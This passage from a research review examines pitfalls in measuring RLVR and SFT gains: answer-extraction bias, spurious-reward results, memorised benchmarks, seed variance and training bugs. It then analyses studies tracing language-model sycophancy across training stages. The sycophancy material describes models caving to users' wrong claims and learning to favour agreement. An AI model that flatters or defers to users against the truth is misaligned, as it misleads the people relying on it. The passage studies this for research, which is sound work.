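| MATH, Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | 30.6 |
| Lyu's ω | A box, then an answer stated in the text | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, then letters anywhere in the text | 1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line that says "Answer:" | −1.8 |

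The Qwen2.5-Math extractor gave the base model 87.0%, against 78.4% from ω, because the base model often wrote out the chosen option on its own line, a format ω doesn't read. On 80 of these questions, the independent readers scored both models at 90%, so the true gain may be close to zero. The loss under simple-evals is just as artificial, since the prompts never asked for an "Answer:" line. Across all of Lyu's combinations of models, tests and prompts, the highest and lowest gains measured with public extractors differed by a median of 15 points.

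The effect nearly vanished in a larger pair, Qwen2.5 32B and a version trained with a different recipe called DAPO, where the format share was 2.1% (interval −18.5% to 19.9%). The base model boxed 99% of its answers when the prompt asked for a box, and the trained model boxed only 15% of its answers when the prompt didn't ask. Lyu had said in advance that a share below 40% would limit the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Size may not be the reason, because the pair also differs in its training recipe and the lab that trained it. A researcher with another pair can count how often each model uses a box.

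A broader extractor can fail too. In a small pilot with Llama 3.1 8B, ω gave the trained model a loss of 19 points, a box-only extractor gave no change, and another public extractor gave a gain of 5. On the ARC-Challenge questions, ω could read 90% of the base model's outputs but only 68% of the trained model's. Among the outputs it could read across the pilot, the trained model was slightly more accurate, at 75.5% against 73.8%. Counting unreadable outputs as wrong is therefore fair only if the extractor reads both models about equally well, which the following figure shows for each model:

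extraction rate = outputs with a readable answer / all outputs

Sometimes the base model really hasn't answered. In another pilot, ω found no readable answer in 45% of outputs from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 24% for its trained version. The trained model scored 12.4 points higher overall, but when ω found an answer, the base model was right 55.8% of the time and the trained model 56.7%. Training had mostly taught the model to give an answer, which is useful to users but weak evidence of better reasoning. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends reporting accuracy on the questions both models attempted as well as the overall score. This helps to separate better reasoning from answering more often, but it shouldn't replace the overall score.

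### Large gains from random rewards

The best-known dispute about base-model scores began when Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers, 24.1 points with rewards for particular wrong answers, and 21.4 points with rewards assigned by coin flip. The same spurious rewards mostly left the scores of Llama and OLMo models about the same or lowered them.

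Random rewards shouldn't teach a model anything, since under GRPO they push equally in both directions on average. But GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability:

1 − 0.2 ≤ p_new(token) / p_old(token) ≤ 1 + 0.2

The training signal that would push the probability further disappears beyond these limits. A token with a probability of 2% reaches the upper limit at 2.4%, but a token at 85% would reach it at 102%, which is impossible, so the limit never stops it from rising. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

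Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python code, although it has no way to run it. Before training it did so in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were correct, against 28.0% of the rest. Random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, the score would have become

0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5%

which is 10 points above the starting score of 49.4% and accounts for about half of the gain. Even that may be generous, because the model may already have been using code on the questions where code helps most.

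A prompt could produce similar gains without training. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", it scored 64.4%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt of the dummy Latin text designers use to fill a page raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, to about 69%, which is two points below the model trained on random rewards.

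### Was the starting score too low?

Chandak and colleagues criticised seven papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for under-reporting the starting model's performance. *Spurious Rewards* reported a MATH-500 score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% in standardised tests. The table shows how much this 14.9-point difference matters.

| What training rewarded | Score after training | Gain over 49.4 | Gain over 64.3 |
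|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The model's most common answer | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Particular wrong answers | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Measured from the higher starting score, the gain from correct rewards shrinks by half, and the gain from random rewards shrinks by more than two thirds. The model rewarded for using a box scores slightly lower than the untrained model.

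The last column is flawed because it shows the difference between scores from two different evaluations. One reader of the critique objected that a better evaluation might also have added 15 points to the trained models' scores, leaving the gains intact. Checking this would require running both models under the same evaluation. Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be ideal but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. They said their main point was narrower, that if better settings can raise the score without training, it is doubtful that the training improved reasoning. The reader accepted this and suggested the milder conclusion that the papers had provided too little evidence for their claims, which seems right because a badly measured gain may still be real.

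Other models trained from the same base suggest that much of the 29.1-point gain was real, but far from all of it. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three of them under the same evaluation as the base model, and they scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, 12 to 15 points above the base. If a better evaluation had added 15 points to the model that Shao and colleagues trained on correct answers, it would have scored about 93%, well above the 82.9% of Qwen's own instruct version. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a commentary on the paper, also notes that some of the gain remains after the baseline is corrected.

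It is also possible to avoid the disputed number altogether. Both trained models took the same test under the same conditions, so the difference between correct and random rewards is

78.5 − 70.8 = 7.7 points

whatever the base model's true score. In effect the model trained on random rewards is a matched control whose rewards carried no information about which answers were right. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls for future work.

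### What later experiments found

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and also tested the base model without Qwen's chat template. The template lowers the base model's score, so much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to what the base model could score without it, as Chandak and colleagues had suspected. But random rewards still raised accuracy, so the low starting score can't explain the whole gain.

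Their explanation is that Qwen had memorised the test, and its answers to incomplete MATH-500 questions also suggest this. Given only the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gave the right answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's score was only 2%.

Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it can't have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers made it worse. They conclude that random rewards help the model retrieve memorised answers. The evidence that MATH-500 leaked is very strong, but the new problems are also of a different type, and a habit that helps with word problems might not help with long strings of arithmetic.

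*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside the model, but it treats as leaked any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. That would also include questions the model had previously answered in a format the extractor couldn't read. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) links the effect of random rewards mainly to a change in the variety of the model's outputs, and uses training problems believed to be new to Qwen. But new training problems don't rule out memorised test questions.

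Luck may also be involved. When Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with random rewards, GRPO raised its score with one random seed and lowered it with another. Two other algorithms, which follow the average effect of the rewards more closely, left the score flat. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues still report the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points but state that large gains from random rewards need not reflect an improvement in ability.

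### How much is chance?

Shao and colleagues did have one test that Qwen can't have memorised, because the 2025 AIME questions came out after the models' training data ended. Training with rewards that weren't based on correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on those questions by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. But AIME has only 30 questions a year, so 4.5 points is less than a question and a half.

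Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how unstable such scores are. One more correct answer adds 3.3 points on a 30-question test and 2.5 on a 40-question test. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed for sampling answers, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across runs. Running the same model on different computer clusters shifted its AIME score by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests.

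Their own results show what ten runs can and can't do. On the 2024 AIME questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 20.7% with a standard deviation of 3.8, and a trained version called SimpleRL-Zoo averaged 22.7% with one of 5.2. The standard error of the difference is

√(3.8²/10 + 5.2²/10) = 2.0 points

so the 95% interval for the 2-point gain runs from about −2 to 6. Another trained version, Oat-Zero, gained 7.3 points, with an interval of about 4 to 11, so it clearly did better on those 30 questions. On the 2025 questions it gained 0.1. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such drops as overfitting to older tests, but two sets of 30 questions can also differ by luck, and repeated runs on the same questions can't reveal that.

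### A paired interval

When both models answer the same questions, the interval should take that into account. Some questions are easy for both models and some are hard for both, and neither kind says much about which model is better. Suppose that a baseline and a tuned model each answer 500 questions once, with these invented results:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model right | 270 | 60 |
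| Tuned model wrong | 30 | 140 |

The baseline scores 60% and the tuned model 66%. Let b be the number of questions that only the tuned model got right, c the number that only the baseline got right, and n the total. Then

gain = (b − c) / n = (60 − 30) / 500 = 6 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(90 − 1.8) / 500 = 1.9 points

and the 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 2.3 to 9.7 points. Someone who had only the two percentages would have to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. The interval would then run from 0 to 12 points, and it would be unclear whether training had helped at all.

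Even with pairing, a very small test gives an imprecise estimate of the gain. If the tuned model gets 4 of 30 questions right that the baseline misses, and the baseline gets 2 right that the tuned model misses, the gain is 6.7 points and the interval runs from roughly −9 to 22.

With several seeds, the researcher first averages each model's results on each question. If d is the tuned model's average on a question minus the baseline's, the gain is the mean of d over all questions, and

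standard error = (standard deviation of d) / √n

Ten runs on 500 questions give less information than one run on 5,000 separate questions, because the ten answers to each question are closely related. If two thirds of the variance in d in the example came from chance in sampling the answers, ten seeds would narrow the interval from ±3.7 to ±2.3 points. Narrowing it below ±2.1 would require more questions, however many seeds were used.

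These seeds affect how a trained model generates its answers. A claim about a training method also needs several training runs, each with its own seed. If three runs gave gains of 3, 6 and 9 points, the average would be 6, but the 95% interval would run from −1.5 to 13.5 because three runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* sets a minimum of three seeds, which is enough to expose a very unstable method but may be too few to confirm a modest gain.

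### Baselines with broken training

A baseline that needs training, such as an SFT checkpoint, can score badly because of a software bug. Papers had reported that several methods that mix example solutions with reinforcement learning in a single stage beat the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the reported advantage to two bugs in the software that had trained the SFT baselines.

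The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training programs split each batch of examples into smaller micro-batches, compute a gradient for each, and add the gradients together before updating the model. DeepSpeed can also save GPU memory by running the update on the CPU, but in that mode it used only the gradients from the first micro-batch. If a batch had eight micro-batches, the model learned nothing from seven of them, and the program gave no error message. The bug had been there since September 2024.

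The other bug affected how a training program called OpenRLHF averages the loss. The correct calculation is

loss = (sum of the losses on all response tokens) / (number of response tokens)

but the program averaged each mini-batch separately and then took the average of those averages. If one mini-batch has 100 response tokens and another has 900, each token in the first counts nine times as much as each token in the second.

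Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without the bugs, three times each, and averaged its scores on six tests.

| SFT training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs | 48.3 |
| Loss bug fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| A separate program without DeepSpeed | 53.8 |

The last two rows match almost perfectly, which is good evidence that the repair was complete. The new methods ran on software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the main bug lowered only the baseline's score. If the bug had affected both sides equally, the comparison would have been much fairer, though it would have been between two badly trained models.

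Poor training settings can distort a comparison as much as a bug can. One paper trained its SFT baseline with a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size of a better configuration. The baseline averaged 48.3 when retrained with the paper's settings and 53.8 with the better ones. The paper's method scored 55.9 on the same tests, so the better settings cut its lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

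With the bugs fixed, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on mathematics, 3.8 points above the best published result for a mixed method. On Llama 3.1 8B it led by 43.7 to 21.5. The objection to the critique by Chandak and colleagues also applies here, because most of the competing scores come from other papers' evaluations. Limozin and colleagues re-ran two of the competing methods on Qwen, once each. One scored 46.3 instead of the published 50.1, so their evaluation doesn't appear to be unusually generous. The Llama result is harder to interpret because the earlier papers also used a simpler prompt for that model. On tests outside mathematics, one mixed method still had the highest published score, 62.5 against 59.9 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

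A lab that trains its own baseline can guard against such bugs by training it again with an unrelated codebase. If the two versions' scores differ by more than scores usually vary between seeds, at least one version is probably faulty.

### What to publish

Most of these disputes lasted so long because outsiders didn't have the files to settle them. The table lists what a study should release for both the baseline and the tuned model.

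| Release | What others can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every output, labelled with its question | Whether another extractor changes the gain, and the paired interval |
| The extractor's code and its extraction rate on each model | Whether it reads both models equally well |
| Full prompts, chat templates and sampling settings | Whether the baseline had a fair chance |
| Every seed, with the score from each run | How much of the gain could be chance |
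| Checkpoints | How both models do with new prompts and tests |
| Training code, settings and software versions | Whether a bug weakened the baseline |

Stored outputs are the easiest of these to share. Ten runs of two models on 500 questions produce 10,000 outputs, or about 20 megabytes at 2,000 characters each. Lyu did all the scoring on a laptop from saved files and published a digital fingerprint of each file so others can confirm it hasn't been altered.

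Chandak and colleagues asked for checkpoints as well as outputs because a different prompt makes the model write different text, so outputs alone wouldn't have settled the disagreement over the 49% and 64% figures. The Spurious Rewards team has since posted links to its code and models, so anyone can test its trained models and the base model under the same evaluation. Readers also need the training settings to check a baseline. Limozin and colleagues could tell that one of the papers had used software affected by the DeepSpeed bug, but the paper's team had not released its configuration, so nobody else can confirm that the bug lowered the baseline.

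## A full comparison: where sycophancy comes from

Two studies from late 2026 cast doubt on many researchers' view that preference alignment causes sycophancy, a model's readiness to agree with users even when they are wrong. Both measured sycophancy at checkpoints between the base model and the finished assistant. Comparing only the base model and the assistant can't isolate the effect of preference alignment. The two studies' findings about base models seem to contradict each other.

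### The usual view and the conflicting reports

People tend to like being told they are right, so a model trained to earn their approval may learn to agree with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this view. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred in Anthropic's preference data. Both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

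Even a slight bias of this kind could matter. If agreement earns an extra reward Δr, the formula given earlier for the best policy under a drift penalty of strength β implies

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(Δr / β)

With β = 0.1, an extra reward of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7. The odds after training also depend on the odds before training, which reports since 2022 disagree about.

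As Yao and colleagues recount, Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with opinions the user had stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues (2023) found the same tendency in large base versions of Google's PaLM, and instruction tuning increased it. But when the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) repeated one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models, the models were barely sycophantic. Reports from 2026 also conflict. Genadi and colleagues found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up about half of their answers when challenged, whereas Gupta and colleagues concluded that base models "barely cave".

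The dispute matters in practice because some proposed remedies subtract a penalty for sycophancy from the reward, and such a penalty would do little about sycophancy that a model learned before preference alignment.

### Three lineages and three tests

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, which all have public checkpoints for each training stage. Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1 8B and goes through the same post-training stages as Olmo 3. SmolLM3's developers used a variant of DPO called APO, then merged the result with another checkpoint.

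The first benchmark, SycEval, measures how often a model gives in to rebuttals. The model answers 500 school mathematics questions and 500 medical ones. For each correct answer, another model writes eight rebuttals that argue for a particular wrong answer. Some of these rebuttals cite an invented paper. The score is the percentage of rebuttals after which the model answers wrongly.

The opinion benchmark comes from the 2022 study by Perez and colleagues. In each prompt, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks a question with two possible answers. The score is the percentage of responses that take the user's side, so a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%.

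ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image. Its prompts are requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and statements that rest on doubtful assumptions. GPT-4o judges whether each response validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. The score is the average rate across four such behaviors.

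| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference alignment | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
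| Social | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points and agreement with opinions by 8 to 20, while giving in to rebuttals fell by 8 to 18. Preference alignment changed the scores much less. It raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and three of those four involved Olmo 3. Across all nine cases, the average score rose by 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference alignment is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

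They also report that every SFT checkpoint scores at least 92% as high as its model does after preference alignment. But the base models score high too, so this figure makes SFT's contribution look larger than it is. On opinions, Tülu 3 rose from 72.1 to 84.8 in SFT and to 92.0 in DPO, so DPO accounts for 36% of the rise up to that point. On the philosophy questions alone, preference alignment was clearly the main cause, since SFT raised agreement only from 75.9% to 77.2% and DPO then raised it to 90.4%. In Olmo 3, more than half of the total rise on opinions came from RLVR, a stage that isn't part of the usual explanation.

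### What the averages hide

Rebuttals succeeded less often overall, but this average combines a fall on some kinds of question with a rise on others. The table gives the percentage that succeeded on each kind.

| Model | Mathematics, base | Mathematics, SFT | Medicine, base | Medicine, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.6 | 37.0 | 66.1 | 86.0 |
| Olmo 3 | 76.8 | 46.9 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
| Tülu 3 | 54.6 | 27.6 | 61.2 | 79.6 |

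After SFT, the models gave in to rebuttals much less often on mathematics but more often on medicine. This may be because a model can check a mathematical rebuttal by redoing the calculation but has no similar way to check a medical claim.

The mix of questions also changed. Only correct first answers receive these rebuttals, and judging by the published rates, mathematics made up about a third of the rebuttals for Tülu 3's base model but 55% for its SFT checkpoint. The SFT checkpoint resists rebuttals better on mathematics than on the other subject, so this shift lowers its average rate of giving in. With the two subjects weighted equally, the fall from base to SFT shrinks from 12.5 points to about 4 for SmolLM3, from 8 to about 4 for Tülu 3, and from 18 to about 14 for Olmo 3.

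On ELEPHANT, the base models were scored only on their coherent responses, which made up 15% to 48% of the total depending on the model and dataset, so the selection bias discussed earlier applies. The filter changes the size of the rise from base to SFT but not its direction. Without it, the base models average 30 to 38, and the rise is 37 to 47 points.

Most of the rise comes from emotional validation and indirect advice. On the requests for advice, the base models validated the user in 37% to 47% of coherent responses, and the SFT checkpoints did so in 65% to 84%. The rate for human respondents was 19%. On the statements with doubtful assumptions, acceptance of the user's framing rose by only 2 to 5 points. A model can acknowledge someone's feelings and still tell them they are wrong, so part of the rise may reflect an assistant's usual tone rather than a greater willingness to mislead.

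Yang and colleagues also ran a test that shows how badly a base model can fail as a baseline. They asked each model for a one-word verdict on Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. SmolLM3's base model excused the author in 0.2% of cases and Olmo 3's in 99.7%. Each base model gave almost every post the same label, so the differences after SFT, an increase of 81.5 points for SmolLM3 and a decrease of 11.3 for Olmo 3, don't measure a change in sycophancy. The social scores in the main table exclude this test.

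### Gap, push and flip

How often a model changes its answer depends on how strongly the user's claim influences it and on how firmly it held the answer to begin with. Yao and colleagues separate the two using multiple-choice questions. They read the probability the model gives to each option, first with the question alone and then with an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". For questions the model gets right by itself, they define

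gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

A flip happens when the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap. In the invented example below, the correct answer is C and the user suggests B.

| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of C | 60% | 96% |
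| Probability of B | 30% | 2% |
| Gap before | log(60/30) = 0.69 | log(96/2) = 3.87 |
| Push | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gap after | −1.31 | 1.87 |
| Flip | Yes | No |

The suggestion cuts the odds of C over B by the same factor, about 7.4, in both models. The base model goes from 2:1 in favour of C to 3.7:1 in favour of B, so it switches to B. The aligned model goes from 48:1 to 6.5:1 in favour of C, so it still answers C. A researcher who counted only flips would conclude that alignment training had made the model resistant to the user, although the user's opinion influenced both models equally. The aligned model would also be more likely to keep a wrong answer it held this strongly when a user tried to correct it.

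The example resembles what happened in real models. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Post-training made the typical lead of a model's top answer over its runner-up 2 to 20 times as large, while accuracy on MMLU changed by only a few points. Larger base models had hardly any larger leads, and the typical lead was smaller in Llama 3.1 70B Base than in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

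### Claims in the prompt and objections in conversation

Every base model gave more weight to some speakers than to others. For example, a professor's claim generally moved the models more than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons on four datasets for each pair of base and released models, and the direction was the same for both models in 196 of 200 cases. They conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining.

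The ordering seems to come from base training, but the strength of the deference often doesn't. Just mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. In the base models, a professor's claim or the user's own opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a mention, multiplying the odds by about 2.7. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it added two to four units, multiplying the odds by between 7 and 55. Post-training made these three models considerably more deferential but left the Llama 3.1 lineage about as deferential as before.

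Giving way in conversation follows a different pattern. After the model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or an alternative answer. To compare answers that the models held equally firmly, Yao and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by the size of the gap. On MMLU, the three base models that could be measured gave up at most 20% of their answers in nearly every group, and almost none in the firmest. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones.

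In the lineages with public intermediate checkpoints, this behaviour was already present after SFT. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2, so preference alignment had no consistent effect here either.

When the user's reply named a wrong answer, the released models adopted it 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. Most of them changed firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, since a model weighing evidence would need more of it to change a firmly held answer. Qwen2.5 Instruct, the main exception, changed nearly all of its loosely held answers but only about a quarter of its firmest, and it kept those firmest answers more often than its base model did.

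### One base model and two results

The two studies seem to disagree about how base models respond to pushback. Yang and colleagues report that base models give in to most rebuttals, while Yao and colleagues report that they largely keep their answers. Both tested Llama 3.1 8B Base, so the choice of model can't explain the difference.

| | Yang and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Mathematics and medicine, answered freely | Multiple choice |
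| Pushback | Always names a wrong answer, often with invented support | Bare, or names a wrong answer |
| Timing | Half after the first answer, half before the question | After the first answer |
| Base model's prompt | Plain text with labels | The chat template of the instruct version |
| Counts as giving in | Any wrong answer | Leaving the correct answer, or adopting the named one |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 59% | At most 20% in each group if bare, about half if an answer is named |

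Most of the disagreement disappears when we compare results for the same type of pushback. Every rebuttal in the first study names a wrong answer, so its 59% should be compared with "about half", not 20%. The results are compatible, but the questions differ too much for either figure to confirm the other.

Other details probably raise the 59%. When a rebuttal followed the first answer, the plain-text prompt ended with the label "Revised Answer:", which implies that the answer needs to change. The aligned models answered in their chat templates without that label. A base model that makes a mistake on its second attempt at a calculation also counts as sycophantic, even if it doesn't adopt the user's answer.

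The two studies also filtered responses differently. Yang and colleagues removed any further questions the model made up and gave no rebuttal when the first answer was off topic. Yao and colleagues dropped cases in which the model's second reply wasn't a letter, which excluded OLMo 2's base model from the conversation test. Neither study's figures therefore cover all of its base models' responses.

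Neither result subtracts the answers a model would have changed without any pressure. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, make that correction for 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They wrote the assistant's first answer themselves, so every checkpoint had the same answer to defend, and compared the user's objection with a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. Their measure is

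effect of pressure = flips after an objection − flips after the neutral remark

The correction can be large. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B abandoned 46% of the supplied answers after the neutral remark. On factual claims, Llama 3.1 8B Base changed its answer only 6 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite view than after the neutral remark, or 13 points more often in a chat template. Much of what the other two studies measured in this base model may therefore be instability. A short opinion may also be easier to resist than a rebuttal with an invented citation, and a supplied answer is not quite the same as one the model chose.

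Olmo 3 7B's base model is far more sycophantic by this measure, at 39 points on the same claims. Huang and Cai found a likely reason in its midtraining, which began when instruction data entered the mix. On a set of moral questions, the effect of a contrary opinion rose from 24 to 59 points in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, and the effect of bare challenges rose shortly afterwards. The finished Olmo 3 base model is therefore probably a contaminated baseline for sycophancy.

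No single training stage explains sycophancy in every lineage. K2-Horizon 3.7B was already sycophantic at its first public pretraining checkpoint, while the first version of Apertus 8B changed little until SFT, which raised the effect from 10 points to 27. Across 29 lineages, the effect typically changed by 11 points between the base and released models, up in some and down in others.

### When preference alignment is the cause

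The strongest evidence that preference alignment can cause sycophancy comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 17 ways. Eleven challenges named no alternative answer, and six named a wrong one. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

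| Checkpoint | No alternative named | Wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, SFT | 12.5 | 97.5 |
| Olmo 3, DPO | 31.6 | 96.7 |
| Tülu 3, SFT | 11.4 | 71.4 |
| Tülu 3, DPO | 7.0 | 61.2 |

DPO more than doubled the rate at which Olmo 3 gave in to challenges that named no alternative answer. When the challenge did name one, the rate was already close to 100% after SFT, so a further rise was impossible to detect. This may be why Yang and colleagues, whose rebuttals all name an answer, found that DPO added only 3.3 points in the same model. Tülu 3 became less sycophantic with both kinds of challenge, in agreement with the other two studies.

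Blank and colleagues traced most of Olmo 3's increase in sycophancy to preference pairs in which the chosen response always came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Training on these pairs alone raised the sycophancy rate to more than a third. Swapping the labels, so that DPO favoured the weaker model's responses, lowered it to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and responses, so the swapped run is an excellent control for the effect of the labels. The model trained on swapped labels also lost much of its accuracy on MMLU, but the sycophancy test used only questions it could still answer.

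These results suggest that the preference stage contributes to sycophancy, but they don't support the usual explanation of how. No annotator chose between the responses in those pairs. Across all of Olmo 3's preference data, the share of responses that agreed with a position the user had taken was about 6% for both chosen and rejected responses. But Qwen3 32B gives in to challenges far more often than Qwen3 0.6B, and DPO seems to have passed on that difference through responses about other subjects. Across 15 models trained on different pairs of teachers, the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in predicted the student's sycophancy well (R² = 0.76).

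The same results weaken another argument for blaming SFT. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity associated with sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. SFT data and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. This would be a good reason to suspect SFT if both stages trained the model to imitate their data, but DPO trains on the difference between two responses, so a small difference repeated over many pairs can have a large effect. The measure may also pick up something other than sycophancy, since one of the highest-scoring datasets consists of math problems about people such as "Mr. Johnson".

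Preference alignment can also change which questions a model gives in on while leaving the average almost unchanged, so average scores like those in the main table don't show the change. Huang and Cai tried to predict the questions on which each released model gives in most, after allowing for answers that change without pressure. The base model's pattern barely helped, the SFT checkpoint's helped somewhat, and the DPO checkpoint's was usually a very good guide. For Tülu 3 8B, using the DPO checkpoint's pattern removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using that of another assistant made from the same base model removed only 19%.

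### What survives and what would settle the rest

Models can become sycophantic without preference alignment. In every lineage with a public SFT checkpoint, the model was already sycophantic by some measure before preference alignment began. Preference alignment doesn't always make sycophancy worse, and in three separate studies, Tülu 3's DPO stage made the model less likely to give in to pushback. But the label-swapping experiment clearly shows that preference alignment can greatly increase sycophancy when the preference data favors it.

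The finding that base models follow claims in the prompt is also well supported, though part of the effect comes from merely mentioning an answer. The finding that they resist bare objections is more tentative. It comes from three base models and did not hold on one dataset with only two options per question, and Genadi and colleagues report the opposite for smaller models. It is still unclear whether SFT makes models more or less likely to give in when the user names a wrong answer, since results differ between mathematics and medicine.

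One experiment could settle most of this. It would give the Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 base models and their descendants the same questions, followed by a bare objection, an objection that names an answer, or a neutral remark. Each base model would see both "Answer:" and "Revised Answer:" as the final label. The experiment would subtract the flips after the neutral remark from the flips after each kind of objection, then compare the models at equal gaps. All the checkpoints are public, so no training is needed.

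A harder problem is that much of the SFT data came from assistants that had already been through preference alignment, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Sycophancy that appears during SFT could therefore come from preference alignment in an earlier model. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning copies of one base model on responses written by people and other copies on an assistant's responses to the same prompts, using several training seeds for each. If only the copies trained on the assistant's responses became sycophantic, the cause could be preference alignment or anything else that shaped the assistant's writing. Repeating the experiment with responses from that assistant's own SFT checkpoint would separate these explanations.
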